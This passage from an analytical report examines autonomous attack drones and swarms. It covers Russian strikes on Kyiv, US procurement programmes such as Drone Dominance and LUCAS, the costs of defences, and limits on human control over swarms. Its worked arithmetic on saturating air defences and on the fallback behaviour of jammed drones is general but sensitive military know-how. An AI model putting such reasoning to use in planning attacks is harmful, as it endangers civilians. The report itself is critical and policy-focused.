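OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that drone attacks on a market injured people. The entry is a machine-written summary of Ukrainian press reports, one of which attributes its account to Beskrestnov. Its title presents autonomy as a fact, but the entry doesn't rule out that an operator was steering through the modem. Software may have chosen the market because of a recognition error or because the drone was built to attack almost anything, or an operator may have seen the market and attacked it anyway.

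Jet-powered drones have struck central Kyiv repeatedly. Rushton (2026), in *Ukraine's interceptor tech outpaced by Russia’s jet-powered Geran-5 drones*, describes a Geran-5 that hit the headquarters of Ukraine's National Academy of Sciences and killed two people. About an hour later, an identical drone struck a private medical clinic a few blocks away. It is unknown whether planners had programmed these buildings as targets, an operator steered the drones to them, or software selected them. The jet engine is not evidence of autonomy, because it makes a drone faster and harder to intercept but does not affect how it is guided.

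The most explicit claim concerns the attack on Kyiv on 2 December 2026. Authorities counted 29 jet-powered drones over the city and its suburbs. The attack damaged four apartment buildings, the National Opera House and the German embassy. The mayor, Vitali Klitschko, said it killed nine people and injured 47, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026). UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* reports 49 injured.

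Both outlets cite a post by Beskrestnov, who wrote that one electronic-warfare system over Kyiv stops Shaheds from using GPS and another blocks radio-controlled ones. He wrote that the remaining drones relied on autonomous guidance and hit the city more or less at random. The New Voice of Ukraine goes further and reports that jamming forced the drones to select targets with their onboard systems. It also cites Beskrestnov as saying that Shaheds that lose remote guidance normally search for a target until they run out of fuel, but that Russia used a different algorithm that day.

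Scattered hits fit this account, but they also fit simpler ones. A drone with the inertial sensor from the earlier example would be about 450 metres off course after five minutes without satellite signals, enough to hit an apartment block instead of a ministry. A drone might also have matched camera images to a map and reached roughly the place planners had chosen. Neither outlet mentions wreckage or recovered software that would favour one explanation over the others.

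Kryzhanivska also reports the analyst Ivan Luzghin's claim that Russia is using Ukrainian cities as a testing range. Russia sent roughly 60 to 65 jet-powered drones against Kyiv in daylight within 48 hours. Luzghin argues that Russia attacks by day to calibrate camera-based AI guidance, and that it uses civilians' videos of the damage to see what the drones hit. Daylight would help an ordinary camera, and Kryzhanivska notes that the drones are more efficient at night, so Russia must have some reason to fly them by day. But a wish to frighten people would be enough to explain the daytime attacks, and Luzghin also names psychological coercion as a motive.

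In all these attacks, people decided to launch explosive drones at a city full of civilians, whether or not software made the final choice. But the role software played affects which rules might have prevented the harm.

### Sudan, Iran, the Gulf and AI at headquarters

In 2026, accounts of the Geneva talks also listed Sudan, Iran and the Gulf among the places where armed forces had used AI-assisted, semi-autonomous weapons. The list is weak evidence because it doesn't identify a weapon, a function or a strike. If "semi-autonomous" is accurate, a person approved the targets. Iran's large drone attacks have relied on programmed routes, which don't need AI.

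Reports about Iran and Gaza often concern software that helps headquarters staff find and rank targets, rather than autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) distinguishes the two. It gives Ukraine as its example of autonomous weapons on the battlefield, and cites US operations in Iran and Israeli operations in Gaza as cases where reports have linked military AI "more broadly" to serious harm to civilians. It also cites +972 Magazine's reporting on Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people as suspected militants.

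Such software can contribute to civilian deaths without any autonomy in the weapon. If it wrongly lists someone as a militant and an officer approves the strike after a brief look, a pilot may drop an ordinary guided bomb. These deaths are evidence of how carefully people check a machine's suggestions, and counting them as autonomous strikes would make autonomous weapons look more common than they are. The distinction between targeting software and autonomous weapons would no longer hold if a headquarters system sent targets straight to drones without human approval, but none of the cases here documents that arrangement.

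### How common independent strikes are

In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that, according to activists, forces have deployed armed drones that can strike targets independently in select instances, but not widely (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Whether that is right depends on what "independently" means.

If it means completing an attack after the pilot has lost contact, the statement is too cautious, because target lock is now used regularly in Ukraine. If it means choosing the target, "select instances" is plausible but unproven. The V2U and some modified Shaheds may do this, as may Swarmer's drones when an operator gives the order in advance, but the public evidence doesn't show that software chose the target of any particular strike. Stop Killer Robots says more confidently that autonomous weapons are now being deployed in Ukraine.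 It links to a New York Times article on Ukraine's AI drones, but in Newser's summary of the paper's reporting, the drones mostly attack targets that a person has picked.

The statement's claim that there has been no widespread rollout is better supported than its other half, at least for swarms, where RUSI and Militarnyi agree. The claim is less certain for single drones, because a drone that picks its own target looks the same from the ground as one that flies to coordinates. A rollout could therefore be under way before outsiders could prove it. In October 2026, Kakissis reported a warning by President Zelenskyy that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as the following year, which suggests he thought it did not yet do so. If Beskrestnov is right about the attack on 2 December, some Russian drones were already choosing targets five weeks later.

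The table covers only AI aboard drones, so it leaves out targeting software at headquarters.

| Case | Function automated | Human role | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Possibly search, selection and attack | Unknown | Good that the weapon was there; weak for any autonomous strike |
| Drone group, Gaza, 2021 | Reportedly search, identification and coordination | Unknown | Weak; officials' statements only |
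| Target lock, Ukraine | Steering to a marked target | Pilot picks the target | Strong |
| Operation Spiderweb, 2025 | Final attack if the signal failed | Planners chose the bases; pilots flew the drones | Strong for the strikes; weak for the software's share |
| Swarmer, Ukraine | Routes, division of tasks, moment of release | Operator sets a zone and orders the attack, perhaps in advance | Moderate; one officer and the maker |
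| V2U, Ukraine | Probably navigation; possibly search and selection | Operator can take over; role in each strike unknown | Strong for the hardware; weak for target selection |
| MS001, Ukraine | Possibly identification and selection | Unknown | Weak; an official's claim |
| Attack on Kyiv, 2 December 2026 | Guidance; possibly selection | People launched the drones at the city; later role unknown | Strong for the deaths; weak for target selection |
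| Sudan, Iran and the Gulf, 2026 | Not specified | Approval, if "semi-autonomous" is accurate | Very weak |

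## What governments and companies are building, and the defences against it

The very large figures that governments announce for their drone programmes measure different things. Some are budget requests that lawmakers have not yet approved, and others are orders for drones that soldiers have not yet received. The gap between announced plans and delivered drones is easiest to see in the United States, because it publishes far more about its programmes than Russia or China does.

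### American plans, orders and deliveries

In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap uncrewed systems within two years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025), the plan was meant to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops, and to make an enemy use an expensive interceptor on each cheap drone. The Pentagon confirmed a few of the systems it chose, including the Switchblade 600 loitering munition and the Altius-600 drone, and kept most of the rest secret. Replicator fell well short of its target. Around the deadline in August 2025, current and former officials suggested that troops had received hundreds of systems, according to DefenseScoop (2025).

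The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) then took over the work. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) calls it essentially a rebranding of Replicator, but its proposed budget is far larger. DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for 2027. That was most of a $75 billion request for drones and defences against them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

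*Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) breaks down a $53.6 billion request for what the Pentagon calls Drone Dominance. This must largely be the same money, since the two sums together would far exceed $75 billion. The request includes $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems of all kinds, $14.4 billion for defences against them, and $4.5 billion, or about 8 percent, for "collaborative autonomy", the item closest to swarming. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also wants roughly $50 billion more as a one-time investment. In October 2026 both sums were still requests.

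Actual orders involve much less money. Travis Metz, who manages the Drone Dominance Program, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in March that it has $1.1 billion to spend on small one-way attack drones over 18 months (*To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base*, 2026). Military operators fly competing drones in trials called Gauntlets, and the Pentagon orders from the companies that do best. It wants more than 200,000 drones by 2027, although the committee's chairman spoke of 300,000. At the first round's price of $5,000 each, $1.1 billion would buy 220,000. Buying 300,000 would require an average price of about $3,700.

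Deliveries from the first round are late. The companies were supposed to deliver half their drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. More than five months after the trial, the programme's tracking site showed that 13,440 of the 22,320 drones ordered had been delivered (Roblin, 2026, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*). Only three of the 11 companies had finished. Three companies' deliveries, including one complete order of 2,000, were still awaiting inspection, so units can't necessarily use every drone counted as delivered.

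Roblin thinks the companies probably fell behind because they were short of motors, batteries, chips and other parts that satisfy American law. The law bars the cheap Chinese components that Ukraine and Russia use. His explanation seems plausible, given how many companies fell behind at once. Owen West, the Pentagon's senior adviser on the programme, had told senators that the orders would strain the domestic supply chain and show where government loans could help.

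The drones seem to be getting better. In the first Gauntlet, only 24 percent flew 10 kilometres. In the second, held in Colorado in late summer 2026, operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 models, and all 11 models tested at long distance reached 15 kilometres, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. The two results are only loosely comparable, because the first is a share of drones while the second counts models, and a model that reached 15 kilometres once may have failed on other flights. The Pentagon now plans to buy about 60,000 more drones. Perennial Autonomy came first in the long-range category, although Roblin found no deliveries listed for the first-round order it had inherited from another company.

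Most of these drones have limited autonomy. Metz said that some in the first round used automated target recognition for the last 100 metres, and that later rounds would reward software that spares the pilot from flying constantly. He also said operators are "on the loop" all the time, a phrase that normally describes people supervising a weapon that picks its own targets. Metz was either using it loosely or describing more autonomy than an ordinary FPV drone has.

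LUCAS is a larger weapon, copied from the Shahed-136. It costs roughly $35,000, according to Breaking Defense, and American forces first used it in combat against Iran in early 2026. The American company Shield AI is adding its Hivemind software so that the drones can work as a swarm. The company told TWZ (2026) that the work would end with one operator directing a group of LUCAS drones in the autumn. How much autonomy LUCAS already has is secret. When Senator Mark Kelly asked whether AI helped choose its targets over Iran, DAWG's director, Major General Steven Marks, said he would answer only in a classified briefing. Production plans are ambitious but at an early stage. In November, a company called Machina won $9 million to prove that its robots can build LUCAS at remote sites, according to *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories* (Altman, 2026).

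The Pentagon has held swarm trials for more than a decade, with modest results. Defense One describes one trial in which about a dozen boats performed very simple manoeuvres and another, called LOCUST, in which drones followed choreographed movements. The current $100 million contest for swarm-command software is harder, and companies must pass each stage to enter the next. Google withdrew in February after an internal ethics review, although its entry had been successful, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

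On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command intended to bring these efforts together, with a target date of 1 October 2027, but the Pentagon still needs Congress to pass the necessary legislation (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). An interim team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the command.

| American programme | Stage reached by late 2026 | Numbers | Stated autonomy |
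|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | Fielded, well below target | Hundreds, against a goal of thousands by August 2025 | Mostly secret |
| Drone Dominance, first round | Partly delivered | 13,440 of 22,320 by 25 August | Piloted; some recognise targets in the last 100 metres |
| Drone Dominance, second round | Tested; purchase planned | About 60,000 | More help for the pilot |
| LUCAS | Used in combat | About $35,000 each | Secret |
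| Swarm software for LUCAS | Demonstration planned for autumn | One operator for a group | Drones coordinate with one another |
| Swarm-command contest | Under way | Up to $100 million in prizes | Software turns orders into tasks |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Announced | Target date 1 October 2027 | Not applicable |

In October, Hegseth said that the Pentagon would be dealing with "hundreds of thousands" of one-way attack systems this year and millions in later years. Deliveries would have to speed up enormously to reach those numbers.

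### Ukraine, Russia and China

Ukraine built about 4.5 million drones in 2025, nearly all of them small, and Metz expected about 6 million in 2026. At that rate, its factories take less than a day and a half to build as many drones as the Pentagon ordered in the first Gauntlet. Ukrainian drones are also cheaper. Metz put their price at between $500 and the low thousands, and hopes to get American ones below $2,000. Ukrainian makers revise their designs about every two weeks, Senator Jeanne Shaheen said after a visit, whereas the Gauntlets run every six months. Metz replied that the software changes much faster than the airframe, and that some companies retrain their models nightly or weekly.

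These totals are a poor measure of autonomy, because most of the drones have a pilot and the totals don't show how many carry guidance software. They also don't show how many are attack drones.

Russia also builds small drones by the million, according to Roblin. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said in January 2026 that Russia was also making about 400 long-range drones of the Shahed family a day. At $35,000 each, those would cost $14 million a day. Marks told the senators about Rubicon, a Russian drone unit that hunts valuable targets and has its own command structure, outside normal doctrine.

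China's strength in drones is better documented in civilian manufacturing than in its military. Its companies hold more than 90 percent of the world market for small non-military drones, according to the Senate committee's chairman, Roger Wicker, and both sides in Ukraine depend on Chinese parts. The Pentagon planned to begin refusing drones with Chinese batteries or motors in August 2026. The rule protects its supply in a war with China but makes the drones more expensive today.

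Public evidence about Chinese military swarms comes largely from exhibitions and state media. In a 2020 video from the state-owned electronics group CETC, a truck with 48 launch tubes fires small loitering munitions. The video shows that China can launch many drones quickly, but launch footage can't show whether the drones then divide tasks among themselves. When Wicker asked West how China's arsenal compared, West said he knew most about the smallest class and gave no comparison.

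### Israel, Türkiye and Europe

The Harpy gives Israel the longest record of fielding weapons that find their own targets. Newer Israeli companies also sell to the Americans. XTEND, founded in Israel, came third in the close-quarters combat category of the second Gauntlet. Türkiye's best-known product in this field is still the Kargu-2, a loitering munition whose maker, STM, denies that it strikes autonomously.

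Much of European drone makers' business has come from Ukraine. In February 2025, the German company Helsing announced that it would build 6,000 HX-2 attack drones for Ukraine, in addition to 4,000 of an earlier model. Helsing says the HX-2 can resist jamming and that software can link several into a swarm controlled by one operator. Skycutter, a British-Ukrainian partnership, had the top score in the first Gauntlet, and the American branch of Croatia's Orqa came second at close quarters in the next one.

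European armies are mostly still planning and testing their own swarms. Britain's defence investment plan includes lethal swarms, and Sweden has shown a group of ten unarmed quadcopters. The British Army says that in the allied trial on Salisbury Plain, a British swarm's findings went to a British server, which passed them straight to American and Australian ones. Armies that buy from a dozen start-ups will need a common format like this before their drones can cooperate.

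### How defenders stop drones

Every defence begins with detection, usually by a mix of radar, cameras, microphones and radio receivers. Small drones are hard to spot because they fly low and reflect little radar energy. Once defenders detect a drone, they can interfere with its signals or electronics, or destroy it.

Jamming is the cheapest defence per drone, since one transmitter can affect many at once. It has also been among the most effective, bringing down drones on 31 percent of the sorties that Jajcay's team flew in Ukraine. But it works only against drones that depend on a signal, and a long-range drone that loses satellite navigation may keep flying and hit something else, as may have happened in Kyiv on 2 December.

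Guns are cheap to fire and can be used against drones that don't rely on a signal that can be jammed. They range from a soldier's shotgun to radar-directed cannon whose shells burst near the drone. Their range is short, so each gun protects only a small area. Armies seldom publish how many rounds or engagements they need to bring down each drone.

Interceptor drones chase an attacking drone and ram it or explode beside it. Ukraine has used them heavily against Shaheds, though Rushton reports that Russia's jet-powered models now outpace them. The United States is also buying them. Its counter-drone task force awarded Perennial a contract worth up to $500 million, but only part of that is for defence, because the contract covers Bumblebee and Hornet attack drones as well as Surveyor interceptors. Lockheed Martin has tested a truck-mounted launcher with its group of cooperating interceptors.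 The company says the interceptors achieved a terminal-guidance lock, "establishing the ability for active intercepts", which is weaker evidence than a count of drones brought down.

Missiles have the longest range and can intercept fast targets, but they are expensive and slow to replace. RUSI estimates that only about 10 percent of strike drones get through Russian air defences to their targets. This is the best available figure for performance, but it combines the effects of missiles, guns, jamming and the drones' own failures, and nobody has published how much each contributed.

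Lasers heat one spot on a drone until something vital burns or breaks. They need a clear line of sight, and rain or fog weakens the beam. They also have to stay on one drone for a moment before moving to the next. Israel's defence ministry announced in December 2025 that it had delivered the first operational Iron Beam laser to its forces. In the Senate hearing, Senator Angus King complained that the United States had been "woefully slow" with such weapons.

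High-power microwaves disrupt or burn out a drone's electronics. The beam is wide enough for one pulse to hit several drones at once, which makes microwaves the defence best suited to dense groups. The American company Epirus says its Leonidas system disabled 49 quadcopters with a single pulse at a demonstration in Indiana in August 2025. The drones were small and at short distance on a test range, so the result doesn't give a success rate for combat.

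For the second Gauntlet, the Pentagon invited its counter-drone task force to try to bring down the competitors' drones, which could have produced better figures. The results announced in September include the attackers' rankings and range but no score for the defenders.

### When more drones arrive than the defence can engage

Suppose 50 drones arrive together. The defence has time to engage 30 of them, once each, and stops 80 percent of those, or 24. The other 26 reach their targets, 6 because the defence missed them and 20 because it never engaged them.

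If *N* drones arrive, and the defence can engage *K* of them and stops each one it engages with probability *p*, then on average *N* − *p* × min(*N*, *K*) get through. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Situation | Arrive | Engaged | Stopped | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50 | 30 | 24 | 26 |
| Every engagement succeeds | 50 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Defence can engage all 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
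| 20 more drones arrive | 70 | 30 | 24 | 46 |

Once a defence is engaging as many drones as it can, every additional drone gets through unless it breaks down by itself. An advertised success rate therefore means little without the number of attackers. If a defence can engage only 60 percent of the drones in a raid and stops 80 percent of those, it stops 48 percent of the raid. Perfect accuracy would raise that to 60 percent, while the capacity to engage every drone would raise it to 80 percent.

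Many drones flying programmed routes saturate a defence as well as a true swarm if they all arrive at the same time, although a swarm could also reassign targets after losing some of its drones.

### What each side pays

At $35,000 each, the 50 drones cost $1.75 million, and the 24 that the defence stops cost $840,000. The next table compares that with the price of the defence's 30 shots. It assumes one missile or interceptor per engagement and an 80 percent success rate for every method, although real weapons' success rates would differ. The missile price is the usual rough estimate for the Patriot system's PAC-3 MSE. The interceptor drone price is a stand-in, the $5,000 that the Pentagon agreed to pay for small attack drones. The laser price is the one Senator King gave.

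| Defence | Price per shot | 30 shots | Compared with the 24 drones stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $4 million | $120 million | About 143 times as much |
| Interceptor drone | $5,000 | $150,000 | Less than a fifth |
| Laser | $0.50 | $15 | Almost nothing |

Cheap interceptors therefore give defenders a cost advantage over long-range drones, reversing the one that Replicator's planners hoped to exploit. Defenders would lose that advantage against the smallest drones. If the attackers were $500 FPV drones, the 24 stopped would cost $12,000, and the interceptors more than twelve times as much.

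The laser figure leaves out nearly everything that makes a laser expensive. If a system cost $20 million and destroyed 1,000 drones before wearing out, each drone destroyed would cost the defender $20,000, excluding crew pay. The table also omits the cost of the radars and launchers that missiles and guns need.

Price per shot also isn't a good guide to whether a defender should fire. Firing a $4 million missile is reasonable if it saves a power station or an occupied apartment block. But a defender who keeps doing this may have none left for the aircraft and ballistic missiles that cheaper weapons can't stop.

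### Why defenders want autonomy too

Time limits the defence in the example to 30 engagements. A drone flying at 180 km/h covers 5 kilometres in 100 seconds. If the defence detects the raid at that distance and has three teams that each need 10 seconds per engagement, each team can engage 10 drones.

If software that sorts the radar tracks, assigns weapons and aims them halved the time per engagement to 5 seconds, the same three teams could manage 60 engagements. They could fire once at each of the 50 drones and use the remaining 10 shots on the 10 they missed. An average of 2 drones would then get through instead of 26, provided the sensors detected the misses in time.

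Faster drones can undo this gain. A jet-powered drone flying at 500 km/h crosses the same 5 kilometres in 36 seconds. In that time, three teams working at the original pace could engage only 9 of the 50 drones, and about 43 would get through. At 5 seconds per engagement, they could engage 21, and 33 would get through. Approving each shot separately could easily take a person several of those seconds, which is why some defensive guns on warships have had automatic modes for decades.

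Defenders can also accept more automation because their targets are machines. An incoming drone has no crew and can't surrender, and over a military base with closed airspace, few harmless aircraft could be mistaken for it. The Pentagon's directive exempts some supervised systems from its extra senior review if they defend a crewed base or vehicle against sudden or saturating attacks and are not allowed to select people as targets. The risk is greater over a city, where the sky may hold police helicopters, air ambulances and the defender's own drones, and where wreckage falls on city streets.

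A laser fixed to a base is hard to use for anything but defence, but an interceptor drone has a camera, a guidance computer and a way of destroying its target, much like an attack drone. Perennial sells both kinds under one contract. The difference may lie partly in which targets the software accepts, and an update can change that, so any rules that treat defensive systems separately would have to cover the software as well as the airframe.

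## What human control over a swarm consists of

People can influence what a swarm attacks at six points, from approving its design to ordering it to abort. Stronger control at one point can partly make up for weaker control at another. For example, a commander who won't be able to recall the drones can limit them to a smaller area or give them less time to search. Decisions made before launch rely on a forecast and cover many possible strikes at once. During the flight, a person can make decisions about a particular target, but only with a working link and enough time to think.

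### Six points of control

| Decision | What the person needs to know | If the link fails afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the design | How often the software errs in the conditions where units will use it | The decision stands |
| Set the types of target | Whether the software can tell them from civilian objects, and whether they are always lawful targets | The drones keep the old list |
| Set the area and duration | Who is in the area, and who may enter it before time runs out | The limits hold only if the drones still know their position and the time |
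| Release the drones | Whether the information behind the settings is still current | Nobody can reverse the release |
| Approve each strike | What the object is, who is near it and which warhead will hit it | The drones hold fire or strike without approval |
| Abort | What has changed since the approval, and which drones are still flying | Only a preset fallback can stop the attack |

The area setting is less reliable when a drone loses satellite navigation, because the drone may not detect that it has crossed the boundary. With the inertial sensor from the earlier example, it could be 1.8 kilometres outside after ten minutes while its software still calculated a position inside.

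Old information also forces a commander to authorise a larger area. If tanks can drive at 30 km/h, a formation spotted by reconnaissance 10 minutes ago may be anywhere within 5 kilometres of where it was seen, an area of about 79 square kilometres. After 20 minutes, the radius is 10 kilometres and the area is about 314 square kilometres. Doubling the delay quadruples the area to search and roughly quadruples the number of civilians the drones may encounter.

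A promise that a person will approve every strike means little unless it also covers what the drones do when they lose their link to the operator. If they hold fire, an enemy can stop the attack with a jammer, but if they carry on, they strike without approval whenever there is jamming, which at the Ukrainian front is much of the time.

An abort order has to reach every drone in the group. Suppose each of 20 drones has a 95 percent chance of receiving it, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 receive it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, and on average one drone continues its attack. Repeating the order would help, though less under jamming. The operator also needs each drone to confirm that it has aborted, since a drone that doesn't reply may still be attacking.

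The operator also loses the ability to intervene shortly before impact. If the video is three seconds old and the operator takes two seconds to react, a drone at 60 km/h flies another 83 metres before it can respond. At 180 km/h, it flies 250 metres. If a child steps into view closer than that, the operator can't react in time to prevent the child from being hit.

### Ten seconds for each strike

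If a swarm proposes 30 strikes in five minutes and one operator has to approve or reject each, the operator has an average of ten seconds per strike to find the object on the screen, judge whether the software has identified it correctly, look for people nearby and weigh the expected harm. Some strikes would get less time, because proposals are likely to arrive in bursts as the drones reach a defended position.

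Israeli officers have reported similar speeds in a real war. They told +972 Magazine that they often spent about 20 seconds on a person whom the Lavender system had marked as a militant, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The Israeli military disputes this account and says its analysts check targets independently.

Suppose a proper check takes 30 seconds and always finds an error, while a 10-second glance finds none. Of the 30 proposals, 6 are wrong because the software mistook civilian vehicles for military ones. The operator has time to check 10 proposals, of which 2 will be wrong on average. How many civilian vehicles are attacked depends on what happens to the other 20 proposals.

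| Arrangement | Correct strikes that go ahead | Wrong strikes that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One operator approves everything after a glance | 24 | 6 |
| One operator checks 10; the rest go ahead unless vetoed | 24 | 4 |
| One operator checks 10; the rest wait for approval | 8 | 0 |
| Three operators check all 30 | 24 | 0 |

The same operator does the same work in the second and third arrangements. Requiring approval prevents every wrong strike but also 16 of the 24 correct ones. A commander under attack will be tempted to switch to a veto, and the people in the four civilian vehicles would bear the consequences.

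If *n* proposals arrive in *T* seconds and each takes *t* seconds to check, checking them all requires at least *nt*/*T* operators, which here is three. Swarm software is attractive partly because it needs fewer people. Swarmer, for example, reduced a crew from nine to three. Carefully approving every strike reduces that saving.

Giving an operator more time to review a target doesn't help if they see only the same faulty information the software used. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says that early in the war with Iran, American forces struck a girls' school labelled as a military facility, reportedly because the data was outdated. It is unclear whether AI contributed to that mistake, but studying the same record for longer would not have corrected it. The operator needs a second source, such as a recent picture from another drone.

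### How well people supervise machines

*Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007) reports a simulator test of 42 US Navy personnel. Each supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles that flew themselves, and redirected them to urgent targets while handling other tasks. With 16 missiles, the operators did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation. The study also suggests that performance declines once an operator is busy more than about 70 percent of the time. By that standard, three operators would be too few for the 30 strikes, because they would be busy all the time. Four would be busy 75 percent of the time and five 60 percent.

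A later field exercise seems more encouraging. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, measured the workload of one commander directing about 100 ground robots and drones at a US Army urban training site. The commander completed the missions, although the estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold. This is good evidence that one trained person can give tasks to a very large group, but much weaker evidence about whether that person could judge the lawfulness of dozens of strikes, since the robots were not attacking anyone.

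Operators also tend to accept a machine's suggestions too readily, which psychologists call *automation bias*. For the 1999 paper *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments during a simulated flight. The instruments were always right, and some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it responded correctly only 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

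If operators made that mistake as often with the swarm, about four of the six wrong strikes would go ahead even if there were enough time to check them all. Students watching gauges are a poor model of soldiers choosing targets, so four is not a reliable estimate. But Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

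*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an identification experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Armies that give operators a brief introduction to AI could therefore end up with the operators most likely to rely on it too much. However, the participants were members of the public, and nobody's life depended on their answers.

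In March 2003, trained soldiers operating an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members, after the system classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the operators had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. They had six times as long as the operator in the example, and only one target to consider.

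### Three phrases for the human role

Diplomats have spent years looking for words that describe adequate control. The oldest of the main candidates is "meaningful human control", which the British campaign group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. The phrase is appealing because it excludes an operator who presses a button without understanding what will happen, but governments can agree to it while disagreeing about what is meaningful. Some supporters want a person to approve each strike, whereas others would accept tight limits on targets, area and time.

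The Geneva draft instead uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and sets out elsewhere what that involves. The control required can vary with the circumstances, so a weapon hunting warships on the open sea might need less supervision than one over a town. Delegates were still debating what the term meant in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). Eleven European countries had submitted a separate paper that year on what they called the "human element".

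In March 2026 the United States proposed replacing "human control" with "good faith human judgement and care". Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that the American delegation refused to accept "human control" and that many others considered the replacement too weak. Varella works for a disarmament campaign, but gives a specific account of the wording. Some delegations object to "control" because existing humanitarian law doesn't use the term. Pakistan replied that states should ask whether a safeguard meets present challenges, regardless of the wording of older treaties.

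The disagreement has practical consequences. Suppose a commander sends ten drones to hunt tanks in a defined area for half an hour, and jamming cuts the link a minute after launch. The American phrase would probably be satisfied if the commander honestly believed the area was empty of civilians and took care to check. The Geneva phrase would require that the settings chosen before launch gave enough control for that particular place. Those settings might be enough in a desert but would be unlikely to be enough in a suburb where traffic changes by the minute.

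"Good faith" also shifts attention from the weapon to the commander's state of mind. An operator who sincerely trusts faulty software is acting in good faith, and automation bias is largely sincere trust. The word "care" may reduce this problem, since ten seconds of attention is not obviously careful. The American approach has some merit, because the law already judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them. But unlike a rule about control, a rule about good faith gives engineers no reason to build a working abort function.

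National policies use still other terms. British policy requires "appropriate human oversight", while a related British document endorses "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Allies whose drones share data could therefore apply different standards in the same operation.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

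The United States set a standard for its own forces before the Geneva proposal. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each strike.

The directive's 2023 text allows weapons with nobody in the loop if they pass the required reviews and tests. A Pentagon official nevertheless told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop".

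Panels of three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sit on both panels. The officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon will finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator. The design must also account for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and the operator's screen must show clearly what the system is doing and how to switch off its functions.

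Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review, as are some defensive systems and non-lethal weapons for use against equipment. Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends on its intended use, so two drones with identical software could face different reviews. Commanders need specific approval to use an exempt weapon for other purposes, but this restriction is an order rather than a technical feature of the weapon. The directive also exempts manually guided munitions, so it may not apply at all to an FPV drone that a pilot steers by hand all the way to the target.

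The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. A weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, targets or surroundings take it outside what officials approved. Some makers of American attack drones retrain their models every night or week. Three senior officials can't review every such change, so someone lower down has to decide which ones are substantial.

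The directive dates from 2012. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, described it as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", Breaking Defense reported.

A larger revision may be coming. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. According to Small Wars Journal's summary, the aim is to ensure that the use of autonomous weapons respects the chain of command. The memorandum also makes commanders at every level personally accountable for meeting its AI requirements.

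Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update could endanger American troops and allies. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Horowitz was less worried. He told NOTUS that the armed forces will want reliable weapons, but he saw a chance for Congress to put the human role into law.

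The Senate's annual defence bill would do some of that. It would forbid the armed forces to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", and would require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress. The bill doesn't define that judgement, so it would write the directive's vaguest phrase into law without clarifying it. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS described it in the summer.

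The 90 days ended on 3 September. No replacement appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best public guide to American policy, though the Pentagon could have revised its practice internally.

### The dispute with Anthropic

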